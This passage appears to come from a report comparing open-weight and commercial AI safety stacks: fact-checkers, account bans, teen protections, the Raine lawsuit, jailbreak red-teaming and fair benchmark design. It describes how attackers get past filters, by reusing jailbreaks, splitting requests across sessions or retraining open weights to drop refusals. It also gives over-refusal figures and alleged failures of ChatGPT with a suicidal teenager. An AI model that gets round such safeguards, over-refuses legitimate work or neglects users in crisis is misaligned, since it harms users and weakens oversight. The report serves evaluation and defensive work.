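On the cleaned data, closed models had a clearer lead. OpenAI's o1, given nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 88.7%, compared with 86.5% for the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 81.2% for MiniCheck. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Llama's score may be slightly inflated because the model helped identify the doubtful labels. MiniCheck fell furthest behind on claims that take several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial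 tables and other complex formats, it scored 59.3% and o1 scored 75.1%. Better training data seems able to close part of this gap. Seo and colleagues added 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, which raised its CoverBench score from 58.5% to 66.0%.

A group of small open models can also judge answers nearly as well as a frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson describe a 2026 preprint in which Onofri and Di Pietro combined ten open-weight judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. The group scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price.

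Newer closed models aren't always better checkers. In *DeepSciVerify* (2026), GPT-5.4 recognized 62% of the scientific claims that a paper's abstract supported, while the much older GPT-4 recognized 81%. GPT-5.4 more often answered that the abstract gave too little information. The project uses those answers to decide when to look beyond the abstract, then has GPT-4 check the more detailed passages.

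Artificial test errors can make any checker look better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four benchmarks. All five had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval, whose errors are artificial, and one reached 0.996. None reached 0.7 on the benchmarks with errors that models made naturally. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because it excludes datasets with planted errors.

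There is very little public evidence on how these tools compare with the grounding services that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* concludes that Google's and Microsoft's services were less accurate than Guardrails AI's own product and its version of MiniCheck. This is weak evidence because the company ranked its own tools first, and the written conclusion gives no scores. Open checkers appear able to compete with closed language models on this task, but it is unclear whether they match the cloud services.

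### Rewriting with evidence and without it

Most open correction tools are based on two older methods. One is RARR, from 2022, which has a language model write questions about a draft, searches for evidence, and edits the parts that disagree with the evidence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that RARR also tries to preserve what the writer meant. Otherwise, it could remove every error by deleting the whole answer.

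Chain-of-verification, from 2023, has the model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer them separately, and then revise. Answering short questions without the draft in view can help the model avoid repeating an error. But without a search the model gets no new evidence, so if it has learned the figure of 221 meters for the length of Millbrook Bridge, it will probably give the same number again. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* cites tests on reasoning tasks in which a second attempt without outside feedback kept old errors or introduced new ones.

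*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three kinds of repair using only open-weight models. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. The software split these into 7,926 claims, and Qwen2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. For claims below 50%, the first method deleted them, the second replaced them with text from the source where possible, and the third had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them. If a replacement introduced new names or numbers, or failed a second check, the software tried a simpler repair and deleted the claim as a last resort.

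Three other open-weight judges, or in one case the same Qwen model, then looked for unsupported content in the results.

| | Original | Delete | Use source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

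All three methods helped, and deletion helped most, but it also removed 38% of the claims, many of which were probably fine. Where human labels were available, only 40% of the claims the checker flagged overlapped with text that people had marked as unsupported. The checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, so its main fault was flagging too much.

The judges agreed on the order but not on the size of the improvement. They were also unreliable, finding faults in 74% to 98% of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean. The order is therefore much better supported than the percentages.

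Rewriting a claim can be worth the extra risk because it can keep facts that deletion would lose. One draft stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing claims with source text sometimes went badly wrong. In one case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, which was faithful to the source but useless to someone asking about the ambiance.

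The pipeline edited about 147 of 1,757 clean answers, or 8.4%. It edited 83.5% of the clean answers that reached the repair stage, but the first filter had kept most clean answers out of that stage. The filter also missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers, which therefore never reached repair.

### When correction causes the error

The most careful recent test used closed models, but it is directly relevant to the open pipeline because the method is the same. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 heart-disease questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared the claims with European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote those that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, with up to three rounds of correction. The team ran every question three times with each of four search setups, or 1,920 runs in total.

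The checker rejected 606 claims on the first pass. A manual review found that only 284 of them, or 47%, were real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker was wrong. The other 87 claims followed another source or another edition of the guidelines.

Many of these were the same claim appearing in several runs. The table shows what happened to the distinct claims.

| | Ended correct | Ended weaker or vaguer | Rewriting introduced an error | Other outcomes |
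|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 real errors | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 75 correct claims that the checker rejected | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 |

Correction fixed about two-thirds of the real errors that the checker caught, but it also turned a fifth of the wrongly rejected claims into errors. When the checker flags a correct dose as wrong, the rewriting model can do little but replace it with a different one.

The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker was still rejecting, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Masimov and colleagues describe the overall improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 faulty claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. Faulty claims fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold.

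Even that leaves out the errors that the checker accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The range is wide, from 95 to 963, but the checker may well have missed more errors than it caught. The reported 1.7% of final answers with real errors is therefore far too low an estimate of how often the answers were wrong.

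A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A developer could also run an open model several times, but this would take more computing and produce more false alarms for the rewriter to act on. To reduce that problem, the developer could send claims to a person when checkers disagree. In the doctor's review, accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong about 12 times as often as other accepted claims.

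### Faithfulness and truth

All the scores for MiniCheck and similar tools measure faithfulness, meaning whether a document supports a claim. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explicitly separates this from testing whether a model knows the right answer. Even a perfect checker would accept the wrong opening date for Millbrook Bridge if the document gave it, and would reject a true claim that the document didn't mention.

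Outdated sources cause the same problem as typing errors. In the cardiology test, 37 of the rejected claims followed a different edition of the guidelines. If the database had held that edition, the checker should have accepted them. Its verdicts would have matched its source just as well, but patients might have received outdated advice.

A checker therefore depends heavily on its search index, the collection of documents it can search. Masimov and colleagues built theirs from 627 records, which they checked by hand against the guidelines. Compared with their simplest setup, restricting the search to the relevant guideline section raised the number of distinct errors caught from 42 to 47 and the share of rejections that were real errors from 45% to 51%. A developer who downloads MiniCheck gets neither an index nor this kind of restricted search. For general questions, the developer also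 needs a web search service, and an open checker can't make up for one that returns poor pages.

Good evidence can matter more than a better model. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization. The study covered 15 models and more than 6,000 political claims, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers concluded that models need evidence someone has selected for them, even when they can reason and search the web. Search tools give closed chatbots an advantage over an open model without search, but don't solve the problem of choosing sources.

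The base model also affects how well drafts are written and repaired. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' test, the small Qwen model received 3,014 claims to rewrite, but only 913 of its rewrites passed the final checks. The cardiology team had GPT-5.4 review GPT-4.1-mini's decisions. GPT-5.4 did not reject 52% of the correct claims that the smaller model had rejected, and it confirmed 82% of the real errors. A stronger checker would have prevented many of the false alarms, but it would have missed some errors and cost more.

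A better base model makes fewer errors for the checker to catch, but general ability doesn't reliably predict how faithful a model is to its sources. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's October 2026 results for summaries, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guesses when it doesn't know a fact, had a rate of 12.1%. A developer choosing an open model for document-based answers should test it on that task, since a model that rarely guesses may still stray from its sources.

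## Which safeguards depend on running the service?

Anyone can download a guard model or a fact-checker and use it to judge text. Other safeguards need information and staff that a download can't provide. A service's operator can tell which account sent a message, what that account did last month and perhaps how old its owner is. The operator can also employ staff to investigate a case and close the account. A developer who installs every open tool described so far still has to set up these safeguards.

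### From flagged messages to closed accounts

For biological risks, OpenAI worries more about persistent probing than about a single bad answer. It expects someone trying to cause severe harm to need tailored help with many steps, and it combines refusals, blocks and bans to slow that person down.

Filters don't have to be perfect if the operator also counts attempts and bans accounts, because bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past every filter, and an attacker needs five useful answers. With 200 attempts, the chance of getting all five is about 37%. If the operator bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls below one in a million. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak will reuse it. A banned user may also open another account.

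Instead of banning an account that reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Staff consider patterns, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits, as well as single requests. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" for work that can be either harmful or useful, so these milder steps matter to people it wrongly suspects.

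The stricter refusal boundary for high-risk accounts is partly built into the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a more cautious setting that the service can switch on. In cybersecurity, this setting rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. In biology, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers at this setting, so it seems to follow the stricter rules reliably. OpenAI gives no matching figure for harmless requests, which would show how much the setting hinders a researcher whose account looks suspicious.

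Enforcement is harder for OpenAI when people use its models through another company's app. API customers can therefore attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI restrict one user without cutting off the whole app. A developer who switches from the API to an open-weight model loses this service and has to handle enforcement alone.

Sometimes the warning comes from a person rather than a classifier. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her legal team the man's chat logs. If he had run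 an open-weight model on his own computer, he would have had no account for a provider to suspend.

### Signals spread over several conversations

A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes people who spread such steps over different sessions, accounts and products. The company has widened the context that its misuse monitors use for high-risk users. OpenAI's safety context system serves a similar purpose for self-harm and violence.

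Counting weak signals can be effective. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. That error rate is far too high for blocking every flagged message, but the operator can wait until an account collects ten flags in a week before acting. A user who sends 200 harmless messages that week would get about two flags. If the errors were independent, fewer than one such user in 20,000 would reach ten, whereas someone in serious distress might reach ten within days.

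Errors cluster, though. A novelist writing about suicide could easily collect ten mistaken flags in an afternoon, so a high count is a better reason to look closer than to act automatically.

This method also requires the operator to link messages to a person and keep at least the flags for a while, often on subjects the person would least want stored. It fails without that link. OpenAI's misalignment monitor can check certain API requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, but it can't join them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A self-hosted chatbot that keeps no history for privacy reasons has the same limitation.

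### Age and identity

Astra's protections for teenagers also combine training with information from the service. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, the model applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. It should also avoid romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher or other trusted person.

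An open-weight model could learn the same behavior, but someone would still have to supply the user's age. Age prediction makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose 10% of a service's users are under 18, and its age predictor recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Out of 1,000 users, 90 teenagers and 45 adults would get the teenage settings, and 10 teenagers would get the adult ones.

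Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenage users. The tests ran with the age protections already on, so they measure how the model treats someone the service has identified as a teenager, not how often ChatGPT identifies one.

Trusted access loosens the rules for users whose identity has been checked. OpenAI's biology program is for organizations, and OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use. The cyber program also accepts individuals who verify their identity. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help. To use Daybreak Blue, the tier that unlocks most exploit writing, individuals must also turn on extra account security, because anyone who took over a defender's account would gain the defender's permissions.

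### The Raine case

Detecting danger helps only if the operator acts on it. Failure to act is a central allegation in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Fortune (2025) also reported the 377 flags.

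The lawyers say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI allegedly never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused other requests, such as one for the full text of a copyrighted book.

These are allegations. The lawyers describe OpenAI's moderation API as a core part of ChatGPT, but a high API score wouldn't by itself prove that ChatGPT's own classifiers raised a flag at the time.

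Detection also seems to have failed. According to Edelson PC, the moderation API gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Raine sent, which showed his preparations. A safeguard that counted earlier flags, rather than checking only that image, could have prompted someone to step in weeks before.

OpenAI deliberately had ChatGPT continue conversations about self-harm. Its guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. TIME reports that the May 2024 version stated that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while forbidding it to encourage self-harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team confirmed to the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT this way.

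The family's lawyers say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. There is also a reasonable argument for the policy, since a person in crisis may feel abandoned if the chatbot ends the conversation. But an operator can instead respond to a flag by alerting a parent, asking a trained person to read the conversation, or moving the account to stricter settings.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argued that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

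The two accounts are partly compatible, because ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times without OpenAI doing anything outside the chat. If so, the number of referrals strengthens the family's point in one respect, since it suggests that the model often detected the danger. A referral also leaves the next step to the person in crisis.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", which is a technical reason not to rely on the model alone. A rule that counts flags on an account doesn't depend on that training, so it should keep working even if the training degrades.

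After the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when it determines that a teenager may be in distress. Murphy's *Order Re* (2026), a California court order, lists their suit among several coordinated cases about ChatGPT. There were 33 by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newer suits, a father alleges that in spring 2026 ChatGPT neither ended a conversation with his suicidal 15-year-old son nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability law.

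### Reviewers, real traffic and paid attackers

Human review takes a lot of staff time on a large service but can take little on a small one. If a service has a million conversations a day and sends 0.05% of them to reviewers, they get 500 cases. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a day. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 daily conversations would have five cases, or 25 minutes of work. The small operator's difficulty is having a qualified reviewer available when a case arrives.

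Size is a much bigger advantage in collecting examples. OpenAI uses real conversations to train Astra's biology refusals and to build cybersecurity exercises, which it considers much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones. It also builds safety tests from conversations in which existing models did not give ideal answers. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a new kind of jailbreak, a service with ten million conversations a day would receive 100 of them daily. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would receive one every 100 days, and its operators might not recognize it.

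Developers of open guard models mostly have to work without traffic from a live service, so they use public datasets and synthetic examples, as Astroware did for HaloGuard. An operator can add its own flagged conversations, but it has to protect the privacy of the people in them, and a small service may have only a few dozen useful cases.

Companies also pay to find attacks before users do. OpenAI counted 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of Astra's automated red-teaming, which would take a single A100 about 23 years and a small company with eight of them almost three. Training both HaloGuard models took 78 H100-hours. Even if an H100 does the work of three A100s, OpenAI used more than 800 times as much computing for the red-teaming as HaloGuard's training took. The true ratio may be higher or lower, since both figures leave out some of the computing.

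More computing doesn't guarantee better testing, and OpenAI says its newer attack methods find more weaknesses for the same effort. But the company also reruns a collection of jailbreaks from earlier launches against each new model, and it has outside testers who already know its systems. Small operators can run public jailbreak collections, but these contain only attacks that others have already published. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested an open pipeline that did well on standard tests but did not withstand a determined adversary.

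Finding a jailbreak helps only if someone fixes it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* post describes a rapid-response program that investigates new findings around the clock. Because OpenAI runs the service, it can change a filter once and protect every user. The developer of an open guard can publish a better version, but each operator has to install it, and some will keep using the old one for years.

### Users of a service and holders of the weights

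Whether an open guard can stop someone depends on who controls the computer. The two threat models are a malicious person who uses a service that someone else runs and one who has downloaded the model's weights.

An open guard works like a closed one against users of a hosted service. The operator routes every message through the guard, and users can only try to word a message so that it gets through. Someone who has the chatbot model's weights can run the model without the guard, because the guard is a separate program.

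| Safeguard | Against a user of the service | Against a holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Works unless the user gets past it | None, if the holder leaves it out |
| Account bans and age settings | Work until the user finds another account | None, since there is no account |
| Refusals trained into the model | Work unless a jailbreak succeeds | Work until the holder retrains the model |
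| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Limits the help available | Limits the help until the holder adds the knowledge |

Trained refusals are harder to remove than a guard because they are part of the weights, but they aren't permanent. OpenAI uses "helpful-only" versions of Astra, which don't refuse harmful biology requests, to measure what the model can do. People with the skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model so that it also stops refusing. The developer's last real options against such people are to leave dangerous material out of the training data or not to release the model.

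Open-weight models hosted by several companies are a middle case. Each company may set different rules, so a user blocked by one can try another. A careful host protects its own users and limits what people do on its servers, but it can't control the other hosts' rules.

Closed models can also lose the safeguards that depend on running the service if someone steals their weights. A thief who copied Astra's weights could use the model without OpenAI's monitors or account bans. OpenAI therefore protects saved copies of Astra with encryption and access controls, and has dedicated systems to detect attempts to take model weights out of the company.

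How much it matters that people can run an open model without its safeguards depends on the harm. For weapons or serious cyberattacks, the main danger could be a few capable people with the weights, and a guard on a public chatbot wouldn't stop them. But a teenager who confides in a homework chatbot hasn't downloaded the model to avoid its safeguards, and he depends completely on the operator to have installed them. For most everyday harms, an open guard that an operator uses can therefore do as much good as a closed one of the same quality.

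### The advantages of an open stack

An operator who controls the whole stack can do several things that a customer of a closed service can't.

An organization that runs its own safeguards can inspect and publish the rules. If gpt-oss-safeguard blocks a message, staff can look up the rule it cited and show it to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their detailed policies private, so their users have much less information when they think a refusal was wrong. However, attackers can also study published rules, and they can download an open guard model and test attacks on it without risking a ban.

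An organization that runs an open-weight chatbot itself can freeze the version it uses, while a hosted model may change after launch. OpenAI warns, for example, that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A hospital that approves a chatbot in January may want to be sure it is still using the same system in June. With open weights, it can keep the same model, guard, policy and threshold, and rerun its original tests whenever it wants, though it also keeps the same weaknesses until it chooses to update.

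A law firm or clinic that hosts its own chatbot can keep every conversation and safety log on its own machines. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, a commitment not to store their data, so it can't always explain in detail why its misalignment monitor stopped a task. A private operator can keep those details without sending them to a supplier, but has to secure them itself.

Writing their own safety policies may matter most to organizations with unusual needs. A suicide-prevention charity has to discuss subjects that a children's game should avoid. Each can write a suitable policy for an open safety reasoner, whereas a commercial chatbot has to serve both with broadly similar rules. The charity would still need to test its policy in the languages its callers use.

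Full access to activations is mainly useful to operators with technical staff. They can train a probe on their own chatbot's mistakes and check whether the probe still works after they update the model.

### What a small operator could build

Most account-level safeguards need ordinary software more than advanced AI, and ROOST's Osprey already supplies some of that software. The table roughly estimates what a small operator could manage with shared tools.

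| Layer | A workable small version | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Account enforcement | Log the guard's verdicts by account, then warn, restrict or ban | Recognizing the same person on a new account |
| Stricter settings for risky accounts | Use a lower guard threshold or a stricter written policy | No specially trained setting in the model |
| Signals across conversations | Count recent flags with a rules engine | Privacy, and people who write about dark subjects for good reasons |
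| Protections for teenagers | Use known ages and a separate policy | Estimating the age of anonymous users |
| Trusted access | Give wider permissions to verified staff or members | Checking strangers' identities and intentions |
| Human review | Send a few cases a day to a trained person | Cover at night and specialist knowledge |
| Training on real traffic | Add reviewed mistakes to the guard's examples | Too few cases, especially of rare attacks |
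| Red-teaming | Run public attack collections after every update | Finding new attacks |
| Rapid response | Keep a way to switch off a feature or change a policy at once | Learning about an attack before it spreads |

Large companies have the clearest lead in the last three rows, and sharing would help most there. Small operators could pool new jailbreaks and reviewed mistakes, with personal details removed, so that each service can test against attacks seen on the others. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could help participants decide which reports need attention first. ROOST's community could play a similar role for open tools, but sharing sensitive examples requires some control over who joins.

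A small operator can partly make up for its size by knowing its users. A school that runs a chatbot for 2,000 students has their ages in its enrollment records, so it doesn't need to predict them. It can tie each conversation to a school login, count self-harm flags and send worrying cases to a counselor who may already know the student. ChatGPT's reviewers would rarely know the user. But students also use chatbots late at night, so the school would have to decide who reads the flags that arrive then.

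## What evidence would make a comparison fair?

None of the tests described so far ran a complete open stack and a complete commercial chatbot under the same conditions. A test that did would follow roughly this protocol:

1. Compare guard models with guard models, and finished chatbots with finished chatbots.
2. Put both sets of safeguards around the same language model where possible.
3. Judge every answer by one written policy.
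4. Match the false positive rates before comparing recall.
5. Include long conversations, several languages, and harmless questions on sensitive subjects.
6. Give attackers the same time and access against each system.
7. Measure delay and cost.
8. Record versions, settings and dates.

A team can do all of this with open tools. With a commercial chatbot, outsiders need the company's help for several of the steps.

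### Complete systems and bare models

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, already separates finished systems from models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists "AI systems", which may include guard models and filters, separately from "bare models". It grades Mistral Large with output moderation "Very Good" and the bare Gemma 2 9B "Good". Without the labels, a reader might credit Mistral's language model with an advantage that came from its filter. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the system under test must also be a complete, fixed chatbot, so nobody can change the guard during the test.

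The grades are too coarse to separate two good systems. "Good" covers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as a reference based on two small open-weight models, so one "Good" system can give three times as many bad answers as another. Needless refusals don't count against a system, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn an "Excellent". MLCommons also leaves out hazards that emerge only in long conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models got good grades in normal use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

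A comparison of safeguards should test them all on the same language model, because how well a safeguard works can depend on the model. Anthropic's protections against hidden instructions, for example, worked far better on Opus 4.8 than on Mythos 5.

Outsiders can't compare how open and commercial safety classifiers judge the same text unless the company lets them use its classifiers separately. A tester can put an open guard around a commercial model's API, but the API's own filters may stay on. A company could provide this access by letting vetted testers send finished conversations straight to its classifiers.

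Otherwise, testers can compare finished products. Michaelov and colleagues think this could work if the versions were stable, though it wouldn't show why one product did better. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, adds that such tests should reflect the system's purpose and how real users talk to it.

### One policy and one grader

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's test of biology refusals, shows how much a score depends on the policy behind it. Specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Under its policy, a chatbot should refuse to answer 249 of them for any user, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. It should refuse another 149, on dual-use research, for the general public but not for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless.

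The main refusal score combines the first two groups. A service that refused all 249 of the most dangerous requests and deliberately answered the 149 dual-use ones would score only 63%. So would a service that refused every dual-use request but answered 149 of the 249 most dangerous ones. Testers should therefore report the groups separately.

Testers should also write down the policy before the test and have specialists label each prompt by it. An open safety reasoning model can apply that policy as written, but testers can't install the policy in ChatGPT. The main comparison could therefore use only prompts on which both operators' published rules clearly agree, and testers could report results for the disputed prompts separately.

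Testers also need to use the same grader for every system. Marshall and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the requests it should refuse. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the same model scored 61.3% on what appears to be the same set of prompts. The weights are public and fixed, so a model update can't explain the gap. The two teams used different AI judges, and one of Reflection AI's three judges was gpt-oss-120b. Their settings may also have differed.

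This 14-point gap is nearly as big as the 17-point improvement that SecureBio measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Reflection AI's best score for an open model was 77.1%, for Muse Glimmer. A change of judges could erase or triple the difference between that score and Astra's 82.9%, so the two scores don't show that open models have almost caught up.

### False alarms in a million conversations

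Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful material than real traffic does, so the guard that scores best on them may not be the best in real use. The table compares two hypothetical guards.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 0.1% |
| F1 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Harmful conversations caught in a million | 900 | 800 |
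| False alarms in a million | 39,960 | 999 |
| Precision in a million | 2% | 44% |

The last three rows assume that 1,000 of the million conversations are harmful. Guard A would wrongly flag 4% of the other 999,000, or 39,960 conversations. It wins on the balanced test, but in real use about 98% of its flags would be mistakes.

Guard A catches 100 more harmful conversations than Guard B but raises 38,961 more false alarms, or about 390 for each extra catch. That would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal. It might be fine if a flag only triggered a second check, so Guard A could be a good first stage in a cascade.

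The table still doesn't show which guard is better at telling harmful content from harmless content, because Guard A may simply have a lower threshold. A tester could check by raising Guard A's threshold until its false positive rate was also 0.1%. Guard A would be better if its recall were still 85%, but worse than Guard B if its recall fell to 60%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used this method, setting two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations before attackers tested the systems.

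Outsiders can't change a commercial chatbot's threshold, so they should measure how often it refuses harmless requests, then tune the open-source stack to refuse them at the same rate. They should count refusals by the whole stack, including the model's own, since users don't care which part refused.

Matching low false-alarm rates takes a lot of harmless data. On 1,000 harmless items, Guard B would raise about one false alarm. A single false alarm is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, or between 25 and 5,600 false alarms in the million conversations. To estimate the rate to within about a fifth, a tester would need about 100,000 harmless conversations, enough to produce around 100 false alarms.

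### SecureBio's paired scores

OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of high-risk requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones on SecureBio's BioTIER, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting both rates is good practice because a model that refused everything would do well only on the first.

If SecureBio used the published set, Astra answered about 68 of the 398 high-risk requests, down from about 135 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused about seven of the 144 harmless ones, up from one or two. The 95.3% answer rate on those 144 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Many of them are close to dangerous subjects, so Astra probably refuses far fewer than 4.7% of ordinary biology questions.

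To compare an open stack with these figures, a developer could adjust it until it also refused about seven of the 144 harmless prompts, then count how many of the 398 high-risk prompts it refused. The same judges would have to grade both systems for the comparison to be fair, and a larger set of harmless prompts would help a lot.

BioTIER counts any substantive answer to a high-risk prompt as a failure, whether the answer is vague or dangerously precise. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied widely in risk.

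An average can also hide a gap in one subject. Marshall and colleagues found that one theme, which they don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the wrongly answered prompts for each of the four best models. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt on that theme. Testers should therefore check scores by subject, even if they publish only some of them.

### Harmless questions, long conversations and other languages

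The choice of harmless prompts can greatly change how strict a system appears. Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam answered 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but only 81.5% of those in the company's own safety test, which covers many kinds of harm and includes multi-turn conversations.

Matching these prompts with riskier ones can make them informative. Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts for *RefusalBench*. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, so a model that reacts to the subject alone should refuse all three.

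In Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* results, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A test with only dangerous prompts would have rated the nine about equally safe.

The Kimi K2.6 result makes the model look almost unusable for biology, but the same open-weight model looked very permissive in Reflection AI's BioTIER run. There, it refused at most 35.9% of high-risk requests and answered at least 97.7% of harmless ones. Different test prompts may explain part of this gap. The testers may also have used different system prompts, or reached the model through a host with its own filter. A fair test would need to record all of these.

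Long conversations are harder to standardize. If testers send every chatbot the same ten messages, the fifth message may make no sense as a reply to what the chatbot just wrote. A simulated user can respond naturally, but then each chatbot gets a slightly different conversation. The best compromise is probably to give the simulated user the same goal and personality each time, and run enough conversations for the differences to average out.

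BioTIER doesn't yet test multi-turn conversations, since each prompt is a single message. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes jailbreak tests and prompts in other languages only as plans.

Testers should report results for each language separately, or a good English score could hide failures like HaloGuard's in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers should write at least some of the prompts, because translated ones tend to miss local slang and ways of hinting at something.

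### Equal attackers

A stack can look strong because its attackers stopped early. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers sent 695,000 queries to the older system and found 13 serious weaknesses. They sent 226,000 to the system with an exchange classifier and found two. To account for the unequal effort, the team reported rates, which come to one serious weakness per 53,000 queries for the older system and one per 113,000 for the other.

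Two weaknesses are too few to show that the newer system is stronger. If the systems were equally strong, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the team argues that the classifiers mattered much more than the model.

A fair comparison would report results at several attacker budgets, because the ranking can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI reports some of Astra's jailbreak results by attacker budget, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Suppose one safety stack always blocks 90% of harmful requests and always fails on the other 10%, while another gives each attempt a 1% chance of success, whatever the request. After one attempt, the second stack looks better because it holds 99% of the time. After ten attempts they are about level,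 and after 100 the second holds only 37% of the time while the first still holds 90%.

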